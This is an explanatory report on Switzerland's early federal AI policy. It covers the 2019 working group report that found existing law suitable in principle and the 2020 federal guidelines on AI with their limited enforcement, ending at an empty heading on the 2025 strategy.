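# Switzerland's early federal AI policy: the 2019 working group report and the 2020 guidelines

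## How the working group was set up and what its 2019 report covered

Switzerland's early federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) rests on two documents. The first is the December 2019 report *Herausforderungen der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Challenges of Artificial Intelligence"). An interdepartmental working group of federal officials, led by the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI, or SBFI in German), wrote it and found existing Swiss law suitable in principle for AI. The second is a set of seven guidelines for the federal administration, which the same group drafted and the government adopted in November 2020. Neither document is a law, but they matter because they contain the reasoning behind Switzerland's decision not to write a general AI law.

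Switzerland's national government, the Federal Council, has seven members who decide jointly and each head a department (ministry). The departments consist of offices and state secretariats, where officials do most of the drafting. SERI belongs to the economics department and handles education and research policy; it is not a regulator. When the Federal Council "takes note" of a report, it formally receives the text without making it law or adopting every sentence as its own position. It can also issue orders to the departments at the same time, as it did in this case.

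### The mandate of September 2018

On 5 September 2018, the Federal Council updated "Digital Switzerland", its overall digital policy strategy, and made AI one of its central new themes. It told the economics department, and within it the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI), to set up a working group with the other departments by the end of the year. The group's main task was to exchange knowledge and opinions about AI and coordinate Switzerland's positions in international bodies.

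The working group also had to produce a report by autumn 2019. The report was to list existing federal measures on AI, assess from the scientific evidence whether new areas for action were emerging, and consider what transparent and responsible use would require. The OECD's *Interdepartmental Working Group on AI* (2025), an entry in a database of national AI policies, gives the deadline as the end of November 2019. The Federal Council took note of the finished report on 13 December, according to the commentary *Swiss strategy on AI development a positive step forward*.

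The ministers' 2018 decision set some of the policy's aims before the working group began its work. The main aim was to create good conditions for AI, so that its use would bring economic and social benefits and make Switzerland more competitive. The ministers also wanted algorithmic decision systems to be transparent and open to checking, with clear responsibilities. They did not ask the group whether Switzerland should hold the technology back.

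### Members and method

The group had 16 listed members, all from federal bodies. Gregor Haefliger of SERI chaired it, and his colleague Christian Busch managed the project. Six members worked in the economics department, four of them at SERI. Three came from the finance department and three from the department for environment, transport, energy and communications, including two from its Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM). Foreign affairs, defence, home affairs and justice had one member each. All seven departments took part, but economic and research policy had far more seats than law.

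The group chose 17 topics it considered most pressing for the federal government: international bodies; the EU's Digital Europe Programme; the world of work; industry and services; education; science and research; cybersecurity and security policy; media and public opinion; automated mobility; health care; finance; agriculture; energy, climate and environment; public administration; the general legal framework; the courts; and data and intellectual property.

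Each topic went to the office responsible for it. Some offices had already covered their topics well enough. For other topics, the working group set up broader project teams, seven of them large and cross-departmental. In each chapter, an office explained why AI mattered in its field, described the difficulties, listed what was already under way and judged whether that was enough.

Outside experts contributed more to some parts of the report than to others. The Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) prepared the chapters on industry and science. For the science chapter, it interviewed seven experts from different disciplines, then discussed the draft with AI specialists whom the universities' association had proposed. Most of the education overview is based on a text by Pierre Dillenbourg, a professor of learning technologies at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne.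 SERI ran a survey about the EU programme in February 2019. Of the 150 institutions that answered, 84 would have been interested in the programme's AI strand, 61 of them public and 23 private.

The experts on industry and services advised that businesses should deal with the most important difficulties themselves. SATW names contributors from Microsoft, ABB, Siemens, Swiss Re and PwC alongside university researchers, so some of this advice probably came from companies with an interest in the matter, though that does not make it wrong.

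### Four features instead of a definition

The officials declined to define AI. They wrote that no generally accepted definition existed and that the usual ones refer to human intelligence, which itself lacks a clear definition. They added that such comparisons mislead people about what the machines can do. In one of their examples, an image classifier recognised a panda with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added noise too faint for a person to notice, the same classifier identified the animal as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

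AI was also hard to define in practice because people tend to stop calling a task intelligent once machines do it well. Chess computers, for example, were already no longer considered AI. Defining AI by a single ability doesn't work any better, since a criterion such as acting independently would include a toaster with a sensor.

In place of a definition the 2019 report has four structural features. AI systems can:

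1. analyse data of a complexity and quantity beyond the reach of other technologies, above all by learning patterns from the data themselves;
2. make predictions that serve as a basis for decisions, including automated ones;
3. thereby reproduce abilities that people associate with human thought;
4. act largely autonomously on that basis.

Any of these may turn up in ordinary software, but the group argued that their combination makes new applications possible, such as face recognition or fully automated vehicles. It also noted two weaknesses of current systems: often nobody can trace how a result came about, and errors hidden in the data can pass into the results unnoticed.

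The second feature needs care because a prediction is not yet a decision. In the group's medical example, a system estimates from a scan that an enlargement in the liver has about a two-thirds chance of being benign and about a one-third chance of being malignant. To decide whether to order an invasive examination, someone has to weigh the consequences of intervening or not intervening if the enlargement is benign and if it is malignant. In 2019 that was still the doctor's job. Even where the final decision is automated, people have decided how to build the machine, where to use it and when to check its results.

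The officials considered the AI of their day far from comparable with human intelligence. Developers built each system for a specific field, and combining learning algorithms into a working whole took considerable human expertise, which the group did not expect anyone to automate in the foreseeable future. This was a fair description of AI in 2019, but it does not fit the general-purpose models that followed. The group did call its account a snapshot that later developments might overturn. Its method of looking at what an application does to people, rather than at the technology inside it, is less likely to become outdated. That method leads naturally to placing any new rule in the field where the application operates.

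### The evidence that Switzerland was well placed

Switzerland produced relatively few AI papers, but they were cited often. Researchers in the country published 1,685 from 2011 to 2015, against more than 41,000 from China and about 25,500 from the United States. Even per inhabitant, Switzerland trailed Singapore, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. It ranked first in citations adjusted for field, with a score of 2.71, where 1 is the average. Singapore followed with 2.24, the United States had 1.79, and China ranked 34th. In machine learning, the branch of AI behind most recent progress, Switzerland ranked 14th.

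Switzerland's patent ranking also depended on the measure. Swiss applicants filed 0.4% of AI patent applications worldwide, placing the country 16th. A count for 2018 covered only "world-class" patents, the top tenth in a technology by market coverage and citations. Switzerland ranked third in these patents per inhabitant, behind Israel and the United States. It ranked near the middle for the number of AI start-ups in 2018 and among the leading countries per inhabitant, though the working group warned that the national figures were only partly comparable.

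These numbers are decent evidence of the quality of Swiss research but weaker evidence of its recent progress, since the publication data stop four years before the report. The officials noted that Swiss research on handling large quantities of data and on connected devices had grown clearly more slowly than in leading countries, so Switzerland had lost ground in those fields.

SERI later summarised the report as showing that Switzerland was well positioned overall to meet the challenges of AI. That claim is broader than citations and patents can support, since they do not measure whether a supervisor can detect a discriminatory credit model or whether a ministry knows what its own software is doing. The group relied on the offices' assessments of their own fields to judge the state's readiness.

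### Thirty-seven action fields

Each topic ended with one or more "action fields". Each field described a problem, the measures to address it and the office in charge, and stated whether additional action was needed. There were 37 fields in total. SERI's *Artificial intelligence in the ERI sector*, a later web page on AI in education, research and innovation, gives the same number.

By far the most common answer was "no". The first ten topics, from international bodies to health care, contain 21 action fields, and 20 of them were answered "no". The exception was online intermediaries such as search engines and social networks, whose influence on public opinion the officials wanted to study further. In its summary of all 37 fields, the group singled out three matters that existing activities and powers could not cover. These were the intermediaries, the emergence of international law on AI,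 and a possible competence network for AI in the federal administration. The group recommended examining each of them but did not recommend new rules.

For the other 34 fields the answer was "no", but there was still work to do in them, and an office already had the authority to proceed. One of these fields, in automated mobility, was the creation of a legal framework, including permits for automated driving that would yield lessons for revising the Road Traffic Act. The security chapter's four fields, all answered "no", contain a dozen separate measures, among them a study of whether Switzerland needed a national facility for testing AI. In the world of work, by contrast, "no" meant that the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs would keep watching the labour market.

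The ratio is therefore evidence that federal offices had noticed AI and that someone was responsible for nearly every problem they identified. It is much weaker evidence that the measures would suffice, because the office that judged this was usually the one that would have had to admit a gap.

### The call for a national AI strategy

While the officials were writing, others argued that this division of labour was the problem. Curioni, Czornomaz and colleagues made the most detailed case in a 2019 white paper, *Recommendations for an AI Strategy in Switzerland*. SATW's platform on AI organised the paper, but the academy did not put it through its usual review and took no responsibility for the content. The contributors came from IBM Research, universities and foundations. They observed that Switzerland had no dedicated AI strategy and treated AI as one of many topics in "Digital Switzerland".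 They believed the country could lead in selected fields, but only with a structured approach and a common direction for research and development.

Their recommendations covered data, verification, public trust, higher education, and small and medium-sized companies. They proposed that Switzerland become a "safe harbour" for data, with non-profit cooperatives in which citizens control access to their personal data and decide how to invest the revenues. They also recommended that Parliament give people the right to a digital copy of their data, as EU law already did, and that a verification body set ethical and safety requirements for AI systems.

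A second call came from foraus, a Swiss think tank on foreign policy, and swissnex San Francisco, part of the Swiss network for science and innovation abroad. They collected proposals from the public through an online platform, Policy Kitchen, and presented the resulting paper in Geneva on 24 October 2019, seven weeks before the Federal Council took note of the officials' report. They pointed out that more than 20 countries had released or announced national AI strategies within two years, while Switzerland had announced a working group.

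The group knew of the foreign AI strategies but was not persuaded by them. It argued that AI is part of a general digitalisation in which software, robotics, sensors and computing power advance together and are hard to separate, so AI policy belonged inside "Digital Switzerland". The officials also pointed out that Switzerland has no single innovation strategy. Universities, companies and funding bodies set their own priorities, and the state coordinates where necessary. The experts on science and research added that a separate funding programme for AI would make little sense because it would cover too many disciplines to have a focus.

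This answer is fairly strong on research funding. The Swiss system had produced the world's most cited AI papers without a national plan, and foreign strategies differed so much (China wanted to lead the field by 2030, Finland concentrated on applications) that they offered no obvious model. The answer is weaker on proposals such as the verification body, because no university or company could create one with authority over the others. The dispute here is over whether AI raises problems that cut across fields and fall under no single office. The group assigned each topic to an existing office, which was not a method well suited to finding such problems.

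The industry experts whom SATW consulted had asked for a shared national vision for AI. The working group partly accepted this request, replying that the federal government would draw up strategic guidelines and treat AI as a priority within "Digital Switzerland".

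## Why the 2019 report found existing law sufficient

The SBFI report of December 2019 found Switzerland's general legal framework "derzeit grundsätzlich geeignet" (currently suitable in principle) for new AI applications and business models, and saw no need for fundamental changes. The English summary calls the framework "adequate", omitting both qualifications. Both versions warn that the assessment could change quickly because the technology was developing so fast.

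The chapter on the general legal framework divides this finding into three claims: existing law applies fully to AI, it is suitable in principle for new applications given the technology of 2019, and lawmakers should make any necessary changes for the specific application concerned. The first claim is much easier to defend than the second. A ban on discrimination applies to a company's recruiting software just as it does to its recruiters, but it does not help a rejected applicant find out what the software did.

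### The seven policy principles

The officials took their starting principles from earlier government statements on new technology, including reports on industrial policy and on blockchain. Under the bottom-up principle, the state provides good conditions, and companies and researchers choose their own technologies. The state judges a technology by its applications and reviews the rules where a specific use reveals a gap or threatens fundamental rights. Its main task is to remove obstacles to successful use while preventing or reducing harm.

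Under the principle of technology neutrality, the law should treat comparable activities and risks alike where possible and sensible, whatever technology people use. The working group argued that neutral rules are flexible, do not distort competition and are less likely to fall behind technical progress, but it allowed for exceptions.

Under two further principles, anyone who wants new rules must justify them. The state should intervene in markets only if the market fails or an overriding public interest requires it. Private use of AI is permitted by default, so a company's use of AI is not in itself a reason to regulate.

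The last two principles concern fundamental rights and the state's use of AI. Lawmakers must respect fundamental rights throughout the legal system, and the constitution requires the authorities to make these rights effective between private persons where suitable. Public bodies may use AI as an aid, even in decisions about a person's legal position, but only if the law provides a basis for that specific use.

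These principles support different conclusions. The officials wrote that AI could affect practically every fundamental right, and that regulation is needed wherever it does so or existing law proves inadequate. Read literally, that would justify a great deal of regulation, whereas the market principles are reasons against it. The case for leaving the law unchanged therefore depends on whether it already deals with the problems. The officials examined four pairs of technical and legal problems: autonomy and liability, opacity and transparency, bias and discrimination, and data access and data protection.

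The working group also wrote that its report confirmed the value of technology neutrality. Since neutrality was one of the group's premises, that confirmation depends entirely on the quality of its analysis of the four problems.

### Autonomy and liability

Swiss liability law is general enough to cover robots, which the officials classed as things. Only a natural or legal person can be liable, and only because of something that person did or failed to do, even if the machine was running unsupervised. In their view, a machine cannot act intentionally or negligently. They reasoned the same way about criminal law, where prosecutors can treat an offence committed with a robot like one committed with any other object.

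A law-firm guide published by Mondaq lists the main liability provisions. Article 41 of the Code of Obligations covers harm outside a contract, and Article 97 covers breach of contract. Both depend on a duty of care, which courts judge by what a diligent person would have done. Under the Product Liability Act, a producer can be liable for faulty software because case law treats software as a product. Article 58 of the road traffic law makes a vehicle's owner liable regardless of fault, and the guide applies this to self-driving cars.

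Protection is therefore uneven. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car can claim from the owner without proving that anyone was careless. A customer injured by a robot in a shop would generally have to show that someone was careless or that the product was faulty, which is harder if nobody can reconstruct why the robot moved.

The 2019 report noted that the Federal Council had reviewed liability several times, including in response to parliamentary questions about self-driving vehicles and legal personality for robots, and had found no gaps in practice. This was a fair description of 2019, but few autonomous machines were in use then, so the lack of problem cases is weak evidence about the future.

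The 2019 report identified strict liability as a possible remedy if gaps appeared. Under strict liability, a designated person pays for damage even without being at fault. The Swiss legislature introduced it when motor vehicles, nuclear power and genetically modified organisms created new dangers, reasoning that whoever profits from a new technology should also bear its risks. These precedents support waiting, since Swiss lawmakers have experience introducing such rules. They fit less well with technology neutrality, because lawmakers wrote special rules for each of the three technologies.

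*Kopflos klug* (2020), the short version of a study by TA-SWISS, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment, notes that the law assumes a chain of events begins with a person's decision. This assumption becomes harder to maintain as systems make decisions that nobody could foresee. Some legal scholars would apply the rule for animals, under which a dog's owner pays for the damage it causes unless he can show that he took the care the circumstances required. Critics of the analogy reply that someone who uses AI has delegated a task to it, so the chain still begins with that person. Like the Federal Council, the specialists clearly rejected giving AI systems a legal status of their own, at least for the time being.

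### Opacity, transparency and a law still in draft

For decisions that nobody can trace, the officials relied mainly on a statute that did not yet exist. The draft of the revised Data Protection Act dated from September 2017, and Parliament was still debating it when they finished their report. It contained special duties for automated individual decisions, meaning decisions taken solely by automated processing that have legal consequences for a person or significantly affect them. Whoever is responsible for the data must:

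- inform the person about the decision;
- let the person give their view of it, if they ask to;
- have a human being review it, if the person requests this;
- disclose the logic behind it when the person exercises their right to information.

The draft also required an impact assessment before any data processing that could pose a high risk to someone's personality or fundamental rights.

Parliament adopted the act in its autumn session of 2020. A few weeks later, Annex 2 of the Federal Council's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence for the Confederation* summarised it alongside the other laws that apply to AI. According to the annex, these duties do not apply if the person has expressly consented to an automated decision, or if the decision concerns a contract and the person got what they asked for. Federal agencies must label their automated decisions, but the rights to comment and to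 human review do not apply where federal law does not require the agency to hear the person beforehand.

The officials illustrated the duties with a speeding fine. A camera photographs the number plate and the driver, software retrieves the owner's details from the vehicle register, a face recognition tool identifies the driver, and the system issues the fine. Because the decision is fully automated and has legal consequences, the driver must be told that a machine made it and can normally ask for a human to review it. Face recognition also uses biometric data that uniquely identify someone, which the revised act counts as particularly sensitive. A federal agency needs a formal legal basis, meaning a provision in an act of parliament, to process such data.

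The example is weak in practice because the act binds private parties and federal bodies, while speeding fines usually come from cantonal police. The special duties to inform and to offer a review also stop applying if an officer examines the photographs and decides whether to issue the fine, because the decision is then no longer automated. Just clicking "confirm" should not count as human involvement, which the officials defined as an independent assessment by someone free to depart from the machine's result. But the driver cannot easily tell whether the officer made such an assessment, and nobody has to tell him that a machine was involved.

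This gap matters because the officials wanted AI in the federal administration to support staff rather than make decisions on its own, and the act's main safeguards do not cover that use. Specialists surveyed for the TA-SWISS study also feared that public employees would find it hard to justify departing from a system's recommendation.

The constitution partly closes the gap for public authorities, because people's right to be heard obliges an authority to give reasons for its decisions. The officials concluded that a system used in such a decision must reveal the information and criteria it took into account, the assumptions behind the result and the decisive reasons for it. TA-SWISS doubted that this is always possible with self-learning systems. If both are right, an authority cannot lawfully base such a decision on a system that nobody can explain. Private companies have no comparable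 general duty.

The officials also worried about prediction software in the courts. If a program gave a case little chance of success, a court might consider the case hopeless and refuse legal aid, and a person without money could lose access to justice. The officials insisted that courts be able to depart from a program's conclusions, but they recommended only that the government monitor developments.

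For chatbots, the officials relied on the Unfair Competition Act. It could apply if a company failed to tell customers that they were talking to a machine, but the officials saw no reason to examine the question until someone made a specific complaint.

The officials relied on the draft act to address transparency, discrimination and data protection, three of their four problems. Their finding that existing law was suitable therefore depended partly on protections in the revised act, which did not come into force until 1 September 2023, almost four years later. That November, the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner stated that the act applies directly to AI, and that people communicating with a language model have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine. This supports the claim that neutral law can cover new technology.

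### Discrimination and the district that pays late

An AI system can reproduce discrimination already present in its data. In one of the officials' examples, police have concentrated on districts where many migrants live and have therefore made more arrests there. A system trained on these arrests sends more patrols to the same districts, which leads to more arrests and seems to confirm the system's prediction. Removing sensitive information may not prevent this, because software could infer from other data that a job applicant is pregnant, for example, even if the employer avoids asking.

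Swiss law distinguishes between direct discrimination, where someone bases a decision on membership in a disadvantaged group, and indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages such a group. Treating part-time workers worse, for example, can disadvantage women. The Gender Equality Act bans sex discrimination in hiring and employment by private and public employers, and the officials noted that it covers AI-based selection. Annex 2 also lists the constitution's equality provisions, the Disability Discrimination Act, the Civil Code's protection of personality and several international treaties. The officials claimed only that Swiss law can counter the risks "in gewissem Rahmen" (to a certain extent).

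Even where a general ban on discrimination clearly applies, it does not settle how a court should measure equal treatment by an algorithm. The officials noted that equal treatment could mean giving men and women the same chance of a positive prediction, or wrongly rejecting well-qualified men and women equally often. TA-SWISS describes the same conflict in COMPAS, an American system that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. COMPAS wrongly classed Black offenders as high-risk almost twice as often as white offenders, but its maker defended it as equally precise for both groups. Mathematicians concluded that a system cannot achieve both equal precision and equal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates.

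As an example of a possible new kind of discrimination, the officials describe a lender that refuses credit to everyone in a district because a prediction system finds that 80 percent of the residents pay their bills late. As a prediction of who pays late, this rule is 80 percent accurate, but it is wrong about every resident who pays on time.

Most of the equality provisions the officials listed would do little for those 200 people. The Gender Equality Act covers work, not credit, and the Disability Discrimination Act does not help someone whose only disadvantage is an address. The constitution's ban on discrimination applies mainly to the state, and the duty to make fundamental rights effective between private persons falls on the authorities. If many residents belonged to a group with a history of discrimination, the refusals might amount to indirect discrimination, but the applicants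 would still need a provision that covers private lending. The Civil Code's protection of personality is broader, but an applicant would have to persuade a court that refusing a loan because of an address violates their personality rights.

The revised Data Protection Act offers the clearest help. When software alone refuses the loan, the refusal significantly affects the applicant, and the contract exception does not apply because the applicant did not get what they asked for. The lender must therefore inform them, listen to their view and have a person review the refusal if they request it. A resident who has always paid on time can then show their payment record. But these duties neither require the reviewer to approve the loan nor prevent the lender from using the district as a criterion. If a loan officer genuinely makes the decision and uses the score only as an aid, the right to a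 review does not apply.

So the 20 percent who pay on time have a chance to be heard, but no clear protection against being judged by their neighbours' behaviour. The draft act did not yet give them that chance when the officials wrote their report.

### Data access, data protection and copyright

AI needs data, and the officials wanted to make more available, above all by opening up government data. They also recognised that AI weakens the distinction between personal and non-personal data, because a system can combine harmless pieces of information to infer something private. They again pointed to the revised Data Protection Act as the answer. They wrote that Switzerland had little freedom to set its own rules here, since a large departure from the EU's standard could obstruct the free flow of data. The protections they relied on were therefore partly a product of European pressure.

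The officials concluded that existing law was sufficient, but they identified copyright as a potentially considerable obstacle to AI development. Training an AI system usually involves copying the data, which in principle infringes copyright if the texts or images are protected. The officials pointed to a draft revision of the Copyright Act with an exception for text and data mining in basic research. That exception would help universities, but it would not settle whether a company may copy protected data to train a commercial product.

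Ownership of what AI produces was also uncertain. According to TA-SWISS, a work generated entirely by AI would probably get no copyright because no human contributed intellectually to it. An invention could be patentable, and the inventor would be the first person to notice the result and understand that it solves a technical problem. The officials acknowledged that the law might need a change of system ("Systemwechsel") once nobody could reliably tell human creations from those of machines. But they saw no urgent need for reform, because authorities and courts had enough room to develop the existing concepts.

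### What the critics accepted and what they disputed

The Swiss critics did not generally demand a single AI law. TA-SWISS explicitly rejected one, arguing that AI applications are too varied and raise different legal questions. It also opposed requiring general market approval for AI systems. On both points, it agreed with the officials' preference for rules tied to specific uses.

TA-SWISS disagreed with the report on transparency. It wanted people to receive a simple notice whenever the use of AI affects them in a relevant way, whether or not a human makes the final decision. It also wanted those affected, and organisations acting for them, to be able to obtain all the information they need to recognise a faulty result. It argued that the state should meet higher standards than private users, since individuals cannot avoid its authority. The revised act only partly meets these demands,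 because its special duties apply only to fully automated decisions. For other decisions by public authorities, the officials pointed to the constitutional duty to give reasons, but they had no equally strong answer for private companies.

Braun Binder and Egli (2020), in *Switzerland*, a chapter of a report by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, identified another limit. Unlike the EU's data protection regulation, the Swiss draft neither prohibited automated decisions nor gave people a right not to be subject to them. As well as restraining automation, the same revision would enable it, by allowing the customs administration to issue fully automated assessments, and accident and military insurers to issue automated decisions. This is consistent with the officials' principle that the state needs a legal basis for such systems, but a legal basis does not guarantee that their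 decisions are fair.

In August 2021, the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative held a workshop where scholars discussed possible rules, which led to its *Ein Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021). Three federal officials took part, including Thomas Schneider of OFCOM, who had been a member of the 2019 working group. In a later presentation, *Ein Rechtsrahmen für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Schweiz*, Braun Binder and Thouvenin (2024) listed transparency, discrimination, data protection, manipulation and liability as the main challenges. They too favoured technology-neutral rules, but wanted to combine sectoral rules with ones that apply generally. Both had also worked on the TA-SWISS study, so these publications are not fully independent assessments.

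The remaining disagreement is over whether gaps like the one in the lending example need a general rule. The officials held that the Federal Council would watch developments and act if it concluded that existing law no longer dealt with the risks adequately. It could then draw on the laws governing research on human beings and genetic testing. Where existing rules blocked a new application, the officials suggested "sandboxes", controlled trials under relaxed rules that would show which minimum requirements were necessary. They did not specify how much harm, or what kind of evidence, would change the Federal Council's mind.

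## The 2020 guidelines and their use in the federal administration

In March 2019, the federal administration had seven known AI projects, and the SBFI report found none that offices could yet use broadly in their daily work. Four belonged to the Federal Statistical Office, which wanted software to detect changes in land use from aerial photographs, assign economic activity codes, check data for plausibility and find typical patterns in how people draw social benefits. The customs administration was working on data analysis to assess risks and detect smuggling, and was evaluating a chatbot. The State Secretariat for Migration was running a pilot that used machine learning to assign asylum seekers to cantons.

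The officials concluded that a human had to keep the final say, at least in the short to medium term, wherever a decision affected someone's legal position or the state's services to them. They reasoned that AI was a young field with partly unknown error rates, while very few errors are acceptable in public administration. They considered it too early to make recommendations on automated decisions and expected these to come from experience with the first projects. The guidelines are so general partly because they were written before much of that experience existed.

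### From the order to the adoption

The Federal Council took note of the working group's report in December 2019 and ordered strategic guidelines on AI for the federal government by spring 2020. The economics department had to prepare them with the working group and the department for environment, transport, energy and communications. The Federal Council adopted the guidelines on 25 November 2020, about half a year late. At the same meeting it dissolved the working group, which had fulfilled its mandate, and made OFCOM responsible for regularly assessing how offices apply the guidelines, according to the OECD database.

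The drafters drew on four international texts:

- the OECD's AI principles of May 2019;
- the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI by an expert group that the European Commission had set up;
- the Commission's white paper on AI of February 2020;
- a Council of Europe recommendation of April 2020 on how algorithmic systems affect human rights.

The last two appeared only after the Federal Council had ordered the guidelines.

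The guidelines are addressed to federal agencies and to outside bodies that perform government tasks. The Federal Council intended them for four situations: drawing up an AI strategy for a particular sector, writing or adapting rules for sectors that AI affects, developing and using AI within the administration, and helping to shape international rules. Only the third concerns an agency's own AI systems, so much of the text does not address questions such as whether a customs official may rely on a risk score.

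### Four guidelines on building and using AI

The first guideline, "Putting people first", contains the most demanding duties. If an application is likely to affect fundamental rights, the office should carry out an impact assessment, monitor the system continuously and provide suitable safeguards, especially if the system learns by itself. The drafters pointed to existing procedures for the assessment, such as the data protection impact assessment. The office must also protect people from discrimination through technical and organisational measures. It has to use balanced, high-quality data or compensate for defects in the data, and federal systems must protect privacy by default. The guideline also includes broader aims that no office could mark as completed, such as improving people's quality of life and developing society sustainably.

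The third guideline covers transparency, traceability and explainability. People should be able to recognise when a decision is based on AI and when they are dealing with an AI system. The office should disclose the system's purpose, how it works and, within its legal obligations, the training data. People affected directly or indirectly should be able to trace how a decision was reached, and experts must be able to verify how the system operates. The guidelines acknowledge that traceability is a fundamental difficulty for some AI methods, but do not tell offices whether to avoid them.

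The duty to make AI recognisable extends beyond fully automated decisions, to which the special duties in the revised Data Protection Act are limited. If an official decides on the basis of a system's recommendation, the person concerned should arguably learn that AI was involved, although the duty is worded only as a "should".

The fourth guideline, on accountability, is two sentences long. It requires liability to be clearly defined and forbids delegating responsibility to a machine. An office can meet the second requirement by deciding in advance who answers for a system's errors. The first is largely a job for lawmakers, since an office cannot write its own liability law. The guideline is weaker than the 2019 report's position because it does not require a human to take each decision, so an office could fully automate a decision and still accept responsibility for it.

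The fifth guideline, on safety, requires AI systems to be safe, robust and resilient, with safeguards against serious misuse. Offices should track a system's effects to notice risks early and remove or reduce them. The text sets no error rate or test for judging whether a system is robust enough.

### Three guidelines on policy, and an annex on research

The other three guidelines mainly describe what the government wants to achieve. The second guideline, on regulatory conditions, largely restates the policy principles of the 2019 report, including technology-neutral law. It is relevant to officials drafting a new ordinance but has little bearing on those buying a translation program.

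The sixth guideline commits Switzerland to helping shape global AI rules in bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the Council of Europe, and to following developments in the EU and NATO. Under the seventh, Switzerland should work to involve companies, civil society and technical experts in these debates, including people from developing countries. It should also aim to strengthen Geneva as a centre for digital and AI governance.

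An annex applies the same policy to education, research and innovation. It adds a preference for open AI systems wherever possible, particularly in education and science. The annex also calls on universities and other responsible bodies to write their own guidelines for using AI, set research priorities and provide adequate funding.

### "Must be observed", but "to varying degrees"

The Federal Council wrote that the guidelines "must be observed" alongside the constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, but that they apply "to varying degrees" depending on the context in which an office uses AI. It did not explain to what degree they apply in each context. An office can therefore conclude that a guideline has little weight for its project, and the text gives nobody the power to overrule that conclusion.

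The guidelines do not provide for a register of AI systems, a supervisory body or sanctions. Each agency follows developments in its own field and uses the guidelines as a frame of reference. *Guidelines on AI* (2025), another entry in the OECD's policy database, classes them as non-binding. In practice they resemble a general instruction to staff, which a superior may insist on but which gives members of the public no new rights.

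This weakness matters mainly where the guidelines go beyond the law, above all in making AI recognisable when a human makes the final decision. Where a guideline repeats a statutory duty, that duty applies anyway. The ban on discrimination, for example, binds federal offices even without the first guideline.

### The asylum pilot as a test case

The migration office's pilot is an example of what the guidelines could have changed. According to the SBFI report, the office was running a test, limited in duration and number of people, of an algorithm that distributed asylum seekers among the cantons to improve their job prospects. For the method, the officials cited a 2018 article in *Science* by Kirk Bansak and colleagues. The article's algorithm learns from past records which refugees found work where, predicts a newcomer's chances in each place and then matches people to locations. In tests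 on historical data from the United States and Switzerland, the researchers estimated employment gains of roughly 40 to 70 percent over existing practice.

That estimate came from old records, and only a trial could show whether people assigned this way find more work. The pilot was still under way when the officials compiled their list, and they reported no results from it.

The pilot began before the guidelines existed, so the migration office could not have followed them at the start. If they had applied, the first guideline would very probably have called for an impact assessment, because the choice of canton affects where a person lives. The office would also have had to look for discrimination in the records. Suppose employers in one canton had regularly turned away applicants of a certain nationality. The algorithm would predict poor job prospects there for people of that nationality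 and send later arrivals elsewhere. They might get jobs sooner, but the state would build the employers' prejudice into its own decisions. The office would also have had to consider whether employment was the right thing to optimise, since the guideline puts a person's dignity and well-being first.

For transparency, the office should have told asylum seekers that an algorithm had influenced the choice of canton, and it should have enabled them to trace the reasons. Outside experts would have needed enough access to verify how the algorithm worked. Under the accountability guideline, the office would have had to take responsibility for a bad assignment rather than blame the software. The safety guideline would have required the office to track the algorithm's effects, and a trial limited in size and time is a sensible way to begin. The three policy guidelines would have added almost nothing.

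The strictest requirement comes from the revised Data Protection Act rather than the seven guidelines. Under the Act, software that predicts a person's economic situation or work performance counts as profiling, and a federal office needs a formal legal basis for it. If the migration office had ignored the guidelines, an asylum seeker would have had no register in which to find the algorithm and no supervisory body to complain to about the breach.

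### OFCOM's survey of autumn 2022

OFCOM first reviewed the guidelines two years after their adoption, in its *Monitoring of the "Artificial Intelligence" Guidelines for the Confederation* (2022). For the report, it ran an online survey in the third quarter of 2022, aimed at all federal employees whose work involved using or regulating AI. It received 50 responses, 14 of which were consolidated answers from whole agencies.

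A large majority of respondents already knew of the guidelines, but only around half actively used them. OFCOM attributed this limited use to the small number of agencies with AI projects and to the early stage of many of those projects. Respondents applied the transparency guideline most often, followed by "Putting people first". Most found the guidelines useful, and the vast majority saw no need to amend them.

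OFCOM's best example of the guidelines in use is a planned expert system for deciding whether someone counts as employed or self-employed under social insurance law. The office in charge was still assessing whether to use AI in it. Users would learn the main criteria, and the compensation office that handles old-age insurance would still make the final decision. A much weaker example is the revision of the Data Protection Act. OFCOM said the first and third guidelines were being applied to it, but Parliament had adopted the act weeks before the guidelines existed.

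Some respondents found the text too abstract and suggested a checklist or a questionnaire for assessing risks. Others doubted that anyone could meet the traceability requirement with deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Some noted that agencies handling sensitive data cannot always be fully transparent, and one noted that the guidelines had no binding element or sanctions. OFCOM recorded these points but recommended no change. It argued that the guidelines' general wording had kept them up to date, and proposed more discussion of how to apply them.

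The survey is decent evidence that people working on AI in the administration knew the guidelines, but poor evidence that they followed them, because OFCOM relied on employees' own accounts and did not inspect any systems. The sample was small, and those who knew the guidelines may have been more likely to answer. OFCOM was also judging a text that two of its officials had helped prepare as members of the working group.

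OFCOM announced a second evaluation for 2024. OFCOM's web page *AI* (2025), dated 12 February 2025, still describes that evaluation as planned. The page largely repeats the text from 2022, so OFCOM may not have updated it, but there is no sign of a published outcome.

### A competence network and more than 100 projects

The administration built some of what the guidelines lacked separately from them. In 2019, the officials had noted that the administration had little AI expertise and that it made little sense for each office to build up its own. Their idea of a shared advisory network led to the Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence (CNAI). The CNAI started work in 2022, with its contact point at the Federal Statistical Office. It connects specialists and keeps a list of the administration's AI projects, which is the closest thing to a register.

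The federal audit office, the Eidgenössische Finanzkontrolle, found in its *Internationaler Parallelaudit zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025) that federal offices had started more than 100 AI projects, including an automated pollen monitoring network, an energy dashboard and several chatbots. The auditors considered the strategies and rules a solid foundation but found them barely connected to the projects, which individual offices had started on their own initiative. They also found very few projects that used AI to prepare or take administrative decisions. In 2019, the officials had expected recommendations on automated decisions to emerge from practice, but six years later there was still little such practice to learn from.

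### The 2025 strategy and its plan

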